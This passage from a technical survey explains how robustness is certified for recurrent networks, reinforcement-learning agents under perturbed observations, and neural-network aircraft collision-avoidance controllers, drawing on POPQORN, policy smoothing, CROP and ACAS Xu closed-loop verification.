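where xₜ is the new item, W, U and b are fixed weights and σ here stands for the activation function. A change to x₁ alters h₁, which alters h₂, and so on to the end. Random deletion works for such networks too, since it treats the classifier as a black box, but deterministic proofs have to follow the change through the hidden state.

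The direct method is to unroll the network. The verifier makes T copies, one for each step, and connects the hidden state of each copy to the next. The result is an ordinary network with T inputs and no memory, to which bound propagation applies. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, described their version as the first to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. The adversary may change every item by up to ε, and the proof has three stages:

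1. Move forward through the copies and find a lower and an upper limit for every hidden neuron at every step.
2. Move backward from the score of a class and replace each activation function with a straight line above or below it. This leaves a limit on the score that is linear in the inputs x₁ to x_T.
3. Insert the worst permitted change to each item. The upper limit on the score becomes its value at the clean inputs plus ε(‖c₁‖ + … + ‖c_T‖), where cₜ contains the coefficients of item t.

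A binary search then finds the largest ε at which the lower limit for the predicted class is at least as high as the upper limit for every other class. To certify a change to a single word or frame, the verifier keeps only that item's term in the sum. Ko and colleagues used this to find the items to which a classifier is most sensitive.

LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, are harder to bound. They contain gates that control what to store and forget, and they multiply the gates' outputs together. A product depends on two unknowns, so POPQORN encloses it between two planes instead of two lines and finds suitable planes by gradient descent. On a server with 16 graphics cards, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14. The certified radii generally shrank as the number of steps grew.

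### Why the bounds widen

The simplest case is a recurrence in which each step multiplies the possible error e by 1.2:

eₜ = 1.2eₜ₋₁.

After 20 steps the error is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times its original size. If the adversary also adds a new change of size ε at every step, the total error reaches about 187ε. If each step multiplies the error by 0.8 instead, an early error fades, and the total never exceeds 5ε however long the sequence is.

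Some of this growth may be real, since a network can amplify small changes, but some of it arises because the proof overestimates the possible change. Suppose the hidden state is a point with two coordinates, and each step rotates it 45 degrees around the origin. The rotation doesn't change the size of a perturbation, but separate intervals for the two coordinates widen by a factor of 1.41 per step, or 1,024 over 20 steps. POPQORN's linear limits follow a rotation exactly and lose precision only at the activation functions, though each loss still carries through all later steps.

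Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, try to remove the most harmful losses of precision. Their verifier splits a ReLU whose input may be negative or positive into two cases, one for each sign, and repeats the later part of the proof for each. Within each case, the ReLU is exact. In their illustration, the lower limit for the correct class is 0.18 and the upper limit for a rival is 0.21, so the proof fails. After a split at the first step, the correct class's lower limit exceeds the rival's upper limit in both cases (0.23 against 0.19 and 0.27 against 0.17), which certifies the input.

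Each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier estimates how much each uncertain neuron contributes to the class score and keeps the five most influential. It splits the earliest of these first, because its errors would carry through the most later calculations. The test used 50 CIFAR-10 images, each cut into a sequence. For each image, Lin and Hong raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the method without splitting failed, then checked whether splitting could certify the image at that ε. The table shows how many of the 50 images were certified with splitting, for networks with 64 hidden neurons. For tanh, a smooth, S-shaped activation function, a split tightens the limits but does not make them exact.

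| Steps in the sequence | Recovered with ReLU | Recovered with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

A fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the accumulated slack in a longer sequence. For LSTMs with 16 hidden neurons, splitting recovered 32 of 43 failed inputs at two steps but only 8 of 50 at seven. An image counts as recovered even if ε rises by only one increment, so the table doesn't show large increases in the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) bounds the network's sensitivity instead of splitting neurons.

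### Proving something that holds at every step

Unrolling a recurrent network over T steps makes it T times larger, which soon makes exact verification impractical. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids unrolling by proving an invariant, a statement about the network's memory that is true at the start and remains true after every step.

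The example network has one memory cell. At each step it adds the new input to the stored value, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, then outputs and stores the result. All inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the stored value before step t is at most 3(t − 1).

1. Before step 1, the stored value is 0, and 3(1 − 1) is also 0.
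2. If the value before step t is at most 3(t − 1), the step adds at most 3. The value before step t + 1 is then at most 3t, as the invariant requires.
3. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, which is 15 at step 5.

The verifier needs only one copy of the network for this, with the stored value and the time t as extra inputs. It finds the invariant by trial. If it can't prove the invariant with one slope, such as the 3 in this example, it tries a larger one. If the proof succeeds but the resulting limit is too weak to prove the final claim, it tries a smaller slope. When several memory cells influence each other, their slopes must be consistent, so an optimisation program searches for all of them at once.

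On a small speaker-recognition network, the method answered a query covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then ran 2,850 queries on six networks of about 220 neurons, with 2 to 20 steps and changes of up to 0.01 per input value. They proved 67% of the queries, with a median time of about five seconds, and the rest remained undecided.

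These tests were easier than real speech. Each clean sequence repeated the same 40 numbers at every step, and each query asked only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first. The networks were also tiny, with at most eight memory cells per recurrent layer. The tool proved fewer queries for longer sequences because its limits grow linearly with t, while the values in the network usually do not grow. Linear growth is much better than multiplication by 1.2 per step, but it still eventually makes the limits useless.

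### Answers before the end, and sequences without one

For a finished sequence, these certificates cover an attacker who concentrates all the edits in one place, exploits the network's memory or chooses each change after seeing its earlier states. With random deletion, this holds only if the system draws the deletions after the sequence is complete.

A live captioning system has to produce output before the speech ends. A certificate for the final label doesn't cover the earlier ones, so each label needs its own. At AdaptDel's 5,000 runs per text, a speech of 1,000 tokens would take five million runs. One insertion can also change a partial sequence by two edits, so each partial sequence needs a radius of 2 to withstand it. If an attacker puts an X in front of ABCDE, a system that answers after three letters reads XAB instead of ABC, with X added and C missing. Invariants suit this case better,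 since the proof in the example limits the output at all five steps at once.

A server log or a heart monitor's signal can continue indefinitely. At a fixed deletion rate of 99.5%, an attacker who alters one byte in every thousand exceeds the largest radius that can be certified after 139,000 bytes. A recurrent network can have a guarantee that holds at every step if the influence of earlier inputs fades. In the recurrence with a factor of 0.8, the invariant "the error is at most 5ε" holds for every t. With a factor of 1.2, no constant bounds the error for all t. Lin and Hong name classifiers for streams as future work.

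The proofs for recurrent networks also assume that the starting hidden state is known. If a voice assistant keeps its hidden state between commands, an attack on the first command changes the state in which the second begins, so a certificate computed from the clean state no longer applies. The verifier could join the two commands into one longer sequence and certify that. But a wrong response to the first command may lead the user to say something different next, and a limit on the attacker's edits does not bound that change.

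## A game-playing agent: from certified steps to certified episodes

The actions of a game-playing agent affect its later inputs. If it moves its paddle the wrong way in Pong, it misses the ball, and every later image differs from the one it would otherwise have seen. Reinforcement learning trains such agents by trial and error. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and the total reward is the sum of the points the agent collects during it.

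Write sₜ for the true state of the game at step t, π for the policy and δₜ for the adversary's change to the observation. One step of an attacked game is then

aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ), with sₜ₊₁ drawn from P(sₜ, aₜ),

where P gives the probabilities of the next state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced this model in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary can't move the ball, only make the agent see it in the wrong place. But a wrong action changes where everything really is, so the attacked episode and the clean one soon pass through different states, and the sliding-window bound no longer applies.

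### Certifying one step at a time

Early work applied per-input certificates to each step. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) defends an agent based on a deep Q-network. The network estimates each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The defended agent assumes that the true state lies within ε of what it observes, uses bound propagation to find each action's lowest Q-value over those states, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

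Suppose walking straight on has a value of 0.9 at the observed position of a pedestrian, but only 0.1 if the pedestrian is actually ten centimetres further left. Swerving has a value of 0.7, which never falls below 0.6. The ordinary agent walks straight on, but the defended agent swerves because swerving has the higher worst-case value. Robot inputs have different units, so ε is a list with one limit per input.

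Lütjens and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that chooses among 11 headings and has to pass another moving agent. With the defence, the robot collided less often when an attack or random noise shifted the observed position. Its reward rose with ε up to about 0.1, then dropped sharply because the robot ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal, even though every action it took had the best worst-case estimate. According to the paper, this happened because a larger ε brings in states far from the training data, where the network's estimates are wrong. Even with perfect estimates, the robot could freeze if every action might lead to a collision. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, noise lowered the average time from 199 steps to 141, and the defence raised it to 180.

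For these small networks, the computation takes only about 20 milliseconds per decision for all 11 headings. However, the attack in the tests assumed that the robot follows its ordinary rule, so the results don't show how the defence performs against an attacker who targets the defended rule.

The method's lower bound is on the network's estimate, and it applies to the real reward only if training has found the correct Q-values, as the paper assumes. The estimate also depends on the agent reading correct observations from the next step on. The bound therefore covers a perturbation at the current step, but not further perturbations during the rest of the episode.

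Zhang, Chen and colleagues certify the action instead of its value. If no perturbation of size ε can change the action at any step, the attacked episode is identical to the clean one and earns the same reward. This guarantee covers the whole episode, but it needs a certificate at every step. Suppose 499 of 500 steps have one. At the remaining step, the adversary may be able to make the agent turn left instead of right. The certificates for later steps were computed only for states on the right-hand path, so they no longer guarantee anything about the total reward.

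### Adding noise to every observation

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the reward of the whole episode and lets individual actions change. At each step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation and acts on the noisy version. Each decision still needs only one run of the network, because the agent takes no vote.

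The adversary has a total budget B for the episode:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₜ‖²) ≤ B.

The adversary may spread its budget evenly over the episode or save it for the moment when the ball reaches the paddle. Before it chooses δₜ, it may know all earlier states, actions and perturbations, and all the noise the agent has drawn so far. Only the noise the agent has yet to draw is hidden from it.

Suppose the agent wins with probability at least p when it plays with noise and without an adversary. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any such attack it still wins with probability at least

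Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.9 and B = 0.5σ, this is about 0.78. The expression is the same as the worst-case probability for a single smoothed image, with the total budget in place of the size of one perturbation. However, the proof for images doesn't carry over directly by treating the whole episode as one long input.

### Why the proof for images fails

The paper illustrates the problem with a two-step episode in which the true observations are fixed. If both are zero and σ is 1, the two noisy observations are the coordinates of a point in the plane, and over many episodes these points form a round cloud centred on the origin. An adversary that chooses its perturbations in advance moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. The proof by Cohen and colleagues for images compares two such clouds, and the worst classifier has a straight boundary because the clouds are round.

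Now suppose the agent moves left if the first noisy observation is positive and right otherwise. The adversary learns something about the noise from the move. It can then add 1 to the second observation after a move to the left and subtract 1 after a move to the right. This shifts the right half of the cloud up and the left half down. The result is not a shifted copy of the original cloud, so the comparison in the image proof doesn't apply.

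### Moving the budget to the first step

The new proof builds on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests. Consider all events that have probability p without an attack. The lemma identifies the one that an attack makes least likely. It consists of the outcomes for which the ratio of the attacked probability density to the clean one lies below some threshold. With an adaptive adversary, this set can have a very complicated shape. The proof avoids calculating it by replacing the adversary with simpler ones that do at least as much damage in the worst case:

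1. Remove the adversary's own randomness. If it picks a perturbation at random, at least one of its options is at least as harmful as the average, so it can always choose that one.
2. Let it spend the whole budget. If some is left at the last step, it enlarges its last perturbation until none remains.
3. Go to the last step and fix everything that has happened before it. The final perturbation is then a fixed vector. Gaussian noise looks the same from every direction, so only the length of this vector matters, and the proof turns it to point along the first coordinate.
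4. Go back one step. Once the history up to that point is fixed, so is the perturbation there and so is the budget that will remain afterwards. Two perturbations of lengths 3 and 4 have a combined length of 5, and a single perturbation of length 5 at the earlier step gives the same worst-case probability. Replace the two with the one.
5. Repeat until the adversary spends all of B on the first coordinate of the first observation and does nothing afterwards.

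This last adversary doesn't react to anything. It shifts one Gaussian distribution by B, which gives the formula. In the worst case, the two half-clouds in the example therefore give the adversary no more power than a plain shift of the same length.

In a real game, an attacker would usually achieve little by putting the entire perturbation into the first observation. The proof shows only that, for some possible game and policy, this attack does as much damage as any attack of the same size could do in any game. Kumar and colleagues construct such a pair to show that the bound is tight. Their game lasts one step, and the policy has the same straight boundary as the worst classifier for a single image, so a perturbation of size B can lower the policy's chance of winning to exactly the guaranteed level. A proof that uses the rules of a particular game might give a much stronger guarantee.

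The proof makes no assumption about how the game produces its next state, and the event can depend on the whole history. The proof therefore also covers agents that remember earlier observations. The agents in these experiments read the last four or five frames. The adversary alters each frame once, when it arrives, and the agent keeps the altered, noisy version for later steps.

### From winning to scoring

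Many games have a score instead of a winner. If the score is a non-negative whole number, its average is the sum of the probabilities of scoring at least 1, at least 2 and so on, and the formula applies to each of these probabilities. Suppose an agent scores at least one point in 99% of episodes, two points in 90%, and never more than two, for an average of 1.89. With B = 0.5σ, the two probabilities can't fall below 96.6% and 78.3%, so the average can't fall below about 1.75.

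Nobody knows the clean probabilities exactly, so Kumar and colleagues play 10,000 episodes with noise and no adversary and derive lower limits that hold with 95% confidence. For Cartpole, they estimate the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately and divide the permitted 5% error among the 200 estimates, as in the union bound for repeated queries. The operator runs these episodes once, before deployment. The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 episodes would take on one graphics card at the paper's typical speed per episode.

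| Game | What the agent sees | Length of an episode | Total reward | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 measurements, last 5 frames | Up to 200 steps | Steps before the pole falls | 22 to 33 minutes |
| Pong, one round | Images of 84 by 84 pixels, last 4 frames | About 100 steps | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 1.1 to 1.3 hours |
| Freeway | Images of 84 by 84 pixels, last 4 frames | 250 steps | Score for crossing a road | 3.8 hours |
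| Mountain Car | Position and velocity, last 5 frames | Up to 999 steps | 1 if the car reaches its goal in time | 1.9 to 2.5 hours |

The agent in Mountain Car can set its acceleration to any value in a range. Almost any perturbation changes that value a little, so a proof that the action stays the same is of no use. A proof about the final reward works as well here as it does in the other games.

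To judge the certificates, the paper also attacks ordinary agents without noise. In every environment except Mountain Car, the attack perturbs an observation only if this makes the agent take an action with a clearly lower Q-value, and it stops as soon as the action changes to save the rest of the budget. In Mountain Car, it weighs the size of the perturbation against the damage. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward under any attack was higher than the reward the ordinary agent earned under this one. This is a demanding comparison for a certificate, and the result is the best evidence that the method is useful in practice.

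An attack adapted to the smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificates allow. The paper does not settle whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak. A smoothed agent is hard to attack because it acts on a single noisy observation, and an attacker who shifts the average over many noisy copies may still fail on the one the agent acts on.

### What happens in a long episode

The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters when the adversary can change every observation. If each perturbation has size 0.05σ, the total over t steps is 0.05σ√t. The table shows the guarantee for an agent that succeeds with probability 0.99 when it isn't attacked.

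| Steps | Total budget B | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5σ | 0.97 |
| 400 | 1.0σ | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.6σ | 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 2.5σ | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 5.0σ | 0.004 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.91 over 10,000 steps, the limit per step would have to fall to 0.01σ. More noise would also help, but the agent must still be able to play, and a longer game doesn't make it able to tolerate more noise in each image. The sliding-window bound doesn't depend on length, but an altered observation in a game can affect everything that follows.

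In a full game of Pong, for example, which ends when one player has scored 21 points, the certificate failed to guarantee more than an ordinary agent achieved under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that the proof allows for a game in which one perturbation affects all future rewards. In Pong, only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over from one round to the next, so a perturbation in the third round has little influence on the tenth.

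A simple calculation shows how loose the proof's guarantee can be. Suppose the agent plays 21 completely separate rounds, winning each with probability 0.99, and an adversary divides a total budget of 3σ among them in advance. Applying the formula to each round shows that the attack makes the agent lose less than one extra round on average, however the adversary divides the budget. Applied to the whole game, the formula allows the same budget to reduce the probability of a good final score from 0.99 to 0.25. A round-by-round proof for real Pong would need a lower bound on the probability of winning from every position in which a round can begin.

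### Certified actions along the way

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies the state-adversarial process, in which the adversary may change every observation by up to ε but can't save any unused part of that allowance for later observations. It offers three kinds of certificate for agents with Q-networks and a fixed list of actions.

The simplest concerns a single action. The agent adds noise to its observation 10,000 times, averages the Q-values and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and the second-best action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No perturbation smaller than

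r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the action. For q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 1, r is about 0.29. An image classifier can abstain if the certificate fails, but an agent in the middle of a game has to do something, so it takes the best action anyway.

Unlike probabilities, the network's outputs have no natural range, so the method estimates a minimum and maximum from sample episodes and clips the outputs to that range. A poor estimate makes the radius smaller but doesn't invalidate it, since the agent also acts on the clipped values.

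The results differ widely between games. In Freeway, agents that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained to keep their best action under small perturbations played well even with σ = 4 and reached radii above 2.0. Each frame has about 100,000 colour values between 0 and 1, so a radius of 2.0 covers a uniform change of about 1.6 brightness levels. Agents with ordinary training lost their ability to play at much lower noise levels. In Pong, only noise levels of about 0.01 to 0.03 suited most agents. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.03, the largest provable radius is about 0.07, which covers a change of 18 levels in one colour value of one pixel.

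The radius in Pong also changes as the ball moves. It is low while the ball flies towards the opponent, rises when the ball comes back, and drops again once the opponent has missed. When the ball is close, one action is much better than the others, and the wide gap between Q-values gives a large radius. When the ball is far away, all actions are about equally good, so a tiny perturbation can change which one the agent picks. The steps without a certificate are therefore often those where the action hardly matters, but a proof that requires every action to stay the same still fails because of them.

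### Bounds on the reward with a limit per step

For the total reward, Wu and colleagues first use the same noisy policy as policy smoothing, with one noisy copy per step. They treat the noise of the whole episode as a single input and prove a bound on percentiles. In an episode of H steps, the p-th percentile of the reward under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without one, where

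p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For 500 steps and ε = 0.05σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 13th percentile of the clean rewards. For ε = 0.1σ, this lower bound falls to the first percentile. With 10,000 recorded episodes and 95% confidence, the method can't certify anything above about 0.15σ per step, because p′ becomes too small to estimate. The paper also derives a bound on the average reward but describes it as too loose for practical use.

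Their proof assumes that the noise for all steps is known in advance, and they acknowledge that the bound can't be applied against an adaptive attacker. The adaptive lemma should extend the percentile bound to this case. The policies are the same, and perturbations of up to ε per step have a combined size of at most ε√H. Substituting this for B gives the same expression for p′.

### Searching through the possible episodes

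The third method goes back to certified actions and deals directly with the steps where the certificate fails. The formula for r also works for the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on, which gives a list of the actions that an adversary with a limit of ε could bring about in a given state. The method then works as follows:

1. Start from a fixed state with ε = 0. The only possible episode is the clean one, and its reward is the first lower limit.
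2. Raise ε to the next value at which some action on a known path could change.
3. Follow the new action in the simulator, and at each state it leads to, branch again wherever the adversary could force another action.
4. Record the lowest reward over all the paths found so far as the guarantee for this ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no actions are left to add or ε reaches a preset maximum.

Suppose the clean episode earns 3 points and one action in it can change at ε = 0.1. If the episode with the changed action earns 2 points in total and all its later actions are certified at 0.1, the guaranteed reward is 2. The failed certificate lowers the guaranteed reward by one point, but the agent still has a guarantee. The search also covers an adaptive adversary, because it follows every action that a perturbation within the limit could cause.

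In the worst case, the search tree grows exponentially. If no reward is negative, the search can drop a path as soon as its reward reaches the lowest total found so far, and it can store states it has already explored. Even so, Wu and colleagues limited the search to 200 steps in Pong and Freeway, and to 10 steps in Cartpole and in Highway, a driving simulation with five actions. They advise against the method for games with many actions or long episodes.

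| Method | What it guarantees | Network runs per move | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Probability of success or average reward for a total budget | 1 | 22 minutes to 4 hours for the four short games |
| Wu and colleagues, single actions | Each action up to its own radius | 10,000 | 2.5 to 12.5 hours for ten episodes of 500 steps |
| Wu and colleagues, whole episode | Percentile of the reward for a limit per step | 1 | Mostly under 3 hours |
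| Wu and colleagues, search | Lowest reward from one starting state | 10,000 | A few hours to 5 days |

Whether the certified policy is practical to use depends on the number of runs per move. On the paper's hardware, 10,000 runs took 2 to 9 seconds, so 500 moves at that rate would take 17 to 75 minutes. That is fine for comparing training methods, as the paper does for nine of them, but too slow for a live game of Pong.

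The search gave useful results in Freeway. It guaranteed one of the agents, trained against a worst-case loss, 2 points at ε = 1.2 with σ = 0.75, but only 1 point with σ = 1.0. More noise gives a larger radius only if the gap between the best actions doesn't shrink too much. In Pong, the guarantee was above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of ε. Over a wide range of perturbation sizes, the guaranteed reward equalled the agents' reward under a real attack, so no better guarantee was possible there. Agents with the same reward under attack sometimes had very different certificates.

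These guarantees are weaker than they look because each state's certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong. By the paper's formula, the chance that all N certificates are right is 0.95ᴺ, which is 60% for ten attackable states and practically zero for 200. Wu and colleagues argue that real attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their threat model lets the adversary perturb all of them. A union bound would fix this, and for 200 states it would only raise the allowance for sampling error from 1.2% to 2.0% of the range of Q-values.

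The search also requires a game with a known starting state and no chance events. Kumar and colleagues point out that in such a game an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations, which would make it immune to every attack on those observations. They therefore used versions of the Atari games that randomly repeat some of the agent's actions. The search would also have to branch on each of these random events.

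### Rewards and accidents

A guaranteed average reward doesn't limit how bad a single episode can be. In the collision experiment by Lütjens and colleagues, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -0.25 for a collision. If we ignore the discount for later rewards, a robot that reaches its goal in 80% of episodes and collides in the other 20% averages 0.75. A robot that reaches its goal in 75% of episodes and stands still in the rest also averages 0.75, so a certificate for that average doesn't distinguish the robot that collides from the one that doesn't.

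Policy smoothing offers a way around this, because its theorem covers any event that either happens or doesn't in an episode. An operator can therefore certify "no collision at any step" instead of a reward. About 3,000 noisy test episodes without a collision are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a collision in an episode is at most 0.1%. An adversary with a total budget of σ can raise that probability to at most 1.8%, whether it attacks early, late or in reaction to what the robot does.

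That figure applies to the game in which the operator measured p. The theorem does not require a model of the robot's surroundings, but the 3,000 episodes usually come from a simulator, and p may be lower if real pedestrians behave differently. The method also cannot show that a collision is impossible, because no number of test episodes raises the lower limit on p to 1. Proving that requires equations for how the vehicle moves, which are available in closed-loop verification of aircraft controllers.

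## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the network and checking the flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it compares the position, heading and speed of its own aircraft, the ownship, with those of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises the ownship to turn or carry on. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for the computers on many existing aircraft. Researchers later approximated the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

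These networks are a compressed version of an early prototype, not a system in service. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the standards group's controller takes its advice from lookup tables and that the networks are an alternative design. The networks became a standard test for verifiers because they are small and their task is safety-critical.

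Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second respectively. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each advisory therefore affects the next decision in two ways, by helping to select the next network and by influencing the aircraft's path.

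### Properties of one network run

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each property specifies a region of inputs and what the network should output there. Their algorithm searches the region for an input that violates the property, and if none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The algorithm treats the value before and after each ReLU as two separate variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only after five repairs have failed. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination could require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. In the largest test, about 1.5 million splits were enough to prove a property for 41 networks.

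| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 | 4.6 days |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
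| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The designers later judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

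Katz and colleagues also computed ordinary per-input certificates. For one input, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so. For another, the proof that no change of up to 0.1 alters the advisory took about four hours. Their implementation uses floating-point arithmetic and monitors the rounding errors, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

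These are all open-loop properties, which concern a single run of a network, and none of them guarantees that two aircraft stay apart. A network can advise a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and still cause a collision, because the turn may come too late or a later advisory may undo it. Katz and colleagues left the proof that following the advisories prevents collisions to future work.

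### Adding the aircraft to the proof

Closed-loop verification examines the network and the aircraft together. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions from every valid starting position and at every permitted speed. Their model makes the task as easy as possible for the networks:

- The intruder flies straight on at constant speed.
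- The ownship also keeps its speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors make no errors.
- The aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout or approach the same altitude at a steady rate.

The ownship's position (x, y) and heading φ change according to

ẋ = v cos φ, ẏ = v sin φ, φ̇ = u,

where the dots stand for rates of change, v is the speed and u is the turn rate in the current advisory. A flight starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is ten nautical miles. It ends in a near mid-air collision, here simply called a collision, if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left.

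For a fixed turn rate, multiplying the list of positions and velocities by a known matrix gives the state one second later. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives the exact state one second earlier. The aircraft's motion is therefore easy to compute backwards, and the networks are the difficult part.

Bak and Tran handle the networks with state quantization, which rounds the state to a grid before the network runs. With a grid size of 500 feet, horizontal offsets of 30,100 and 30,400 feet both become 30,250. All states in a grid cell then produce the same advisory, which the verifier can find by running the network once. Unlike bound propagation, the method doesn't have to bound the outputs layer by layer, so it works for any size or type of network.

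The search starts from the collisions and goes backwards:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small sets. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets.
2. For one set, compute where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Find the grid cells that overlap with these earlier states. Run the network on each cell, once for each of the five advisories that might have come before, and keep the cells in which it really gives the last advisory.
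4. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, a flight from a valid start to a collision exists.
5. Otherwise repeat from step 2 with the kept states. If none remain, this set of collisions is unreachable.

A flight found this way may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and exact inputs. If the aircraft don't collide, they halve one of the grid sizes and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision that occurs with the original networks.

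A collision in the replay shows that the original networks can let the aircraft collide, but a safety proof applies only to the rounded system. For the proof to cover the flight, the operator would have to install the rounding on the aircraft as well. The proof checks the distance only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, the intruder can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle in half a second, so it could enter and leave between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time.

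### A turn into the intruder's path

The first attempt found collisions within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The aircraft also collided in the replays with the original networks. In one of these flights, the two aircraft would have passed each other safely without the system.

The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind the ownship and slightly to its left. It flies at 1,100 feet per second and the ownship at 114. The ownship is about 2,200 feet to the left of the intruder's path and moving away from it. If both kept flying straight, they would be closest after 62 seconds, about 4,260 feet apart. The table shows what happens instead.

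| Time | Distance in feet | Ownship's heading relative to the intruder's | New advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 | 17° to the left | Clear of conflict |
| 7 s | 54,540 | 17° to the left | Weak right |
| 19 s | 42,714 | 1° to the right | Weak right |
| 54 s | 7,604 | 53° to the right | Strong right |
| 58 s | 3,418 | 65° to the right | Weak right |
| 60 s | 1,299 | 68° to the right | Strong right |
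| 61 s | 254 | 71° to the right | – |

The first right turn stops the ownship from moving away from the intruder's path. After 19 seconds it flies almost parallel to the path, about 2,600 feet to the left. The system keeps advising the same turn, which now carries the ownship back towards the path. By the time the system advises a strong turn, the intruder is seven seconds away. The ownship reaches the path just as the intruder arrives.

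Nobody attacked the system in this flight, and the sensors were perfect. Per-input certificates wouldn't have helped, since they guarantee only that an advisory stays the same when the sensor readings are slightly wrong. If all 61 advisories had been certified, such errors would have led to the same collision. The properties about distant or oncoming intruders don't apply either, because this intruder is faster than the ownship and comes from behind. The mistake was in the order and duration of the turns, which no property of a single network run describes.

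Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so the flight doesn't show whether the original table would have given the same advice.

### Other collisions, and a limited proof

Other flights failed for different reasons. In one, the intruder approached from the side at 1,113 feet per second. The networks output a turn command as soon as the intruder came within range, but the slow ownship still came within 309 feet of it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, although the networks would probably need retraining.

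In another collision, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second and the flight lasted 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advisory jumped from "weak left" to "strong right" as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These two numbers describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause of the collision. A per-input certificate measured on the raw numbers would not cover the jump, because a small interval around −179.9 degrees doesn't contain +179.9.

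Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes after checking 3.7 million cases. But that range starts at about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than airliners cruise. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found another collision with the original networks, though the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other, which only just counts as a collision.

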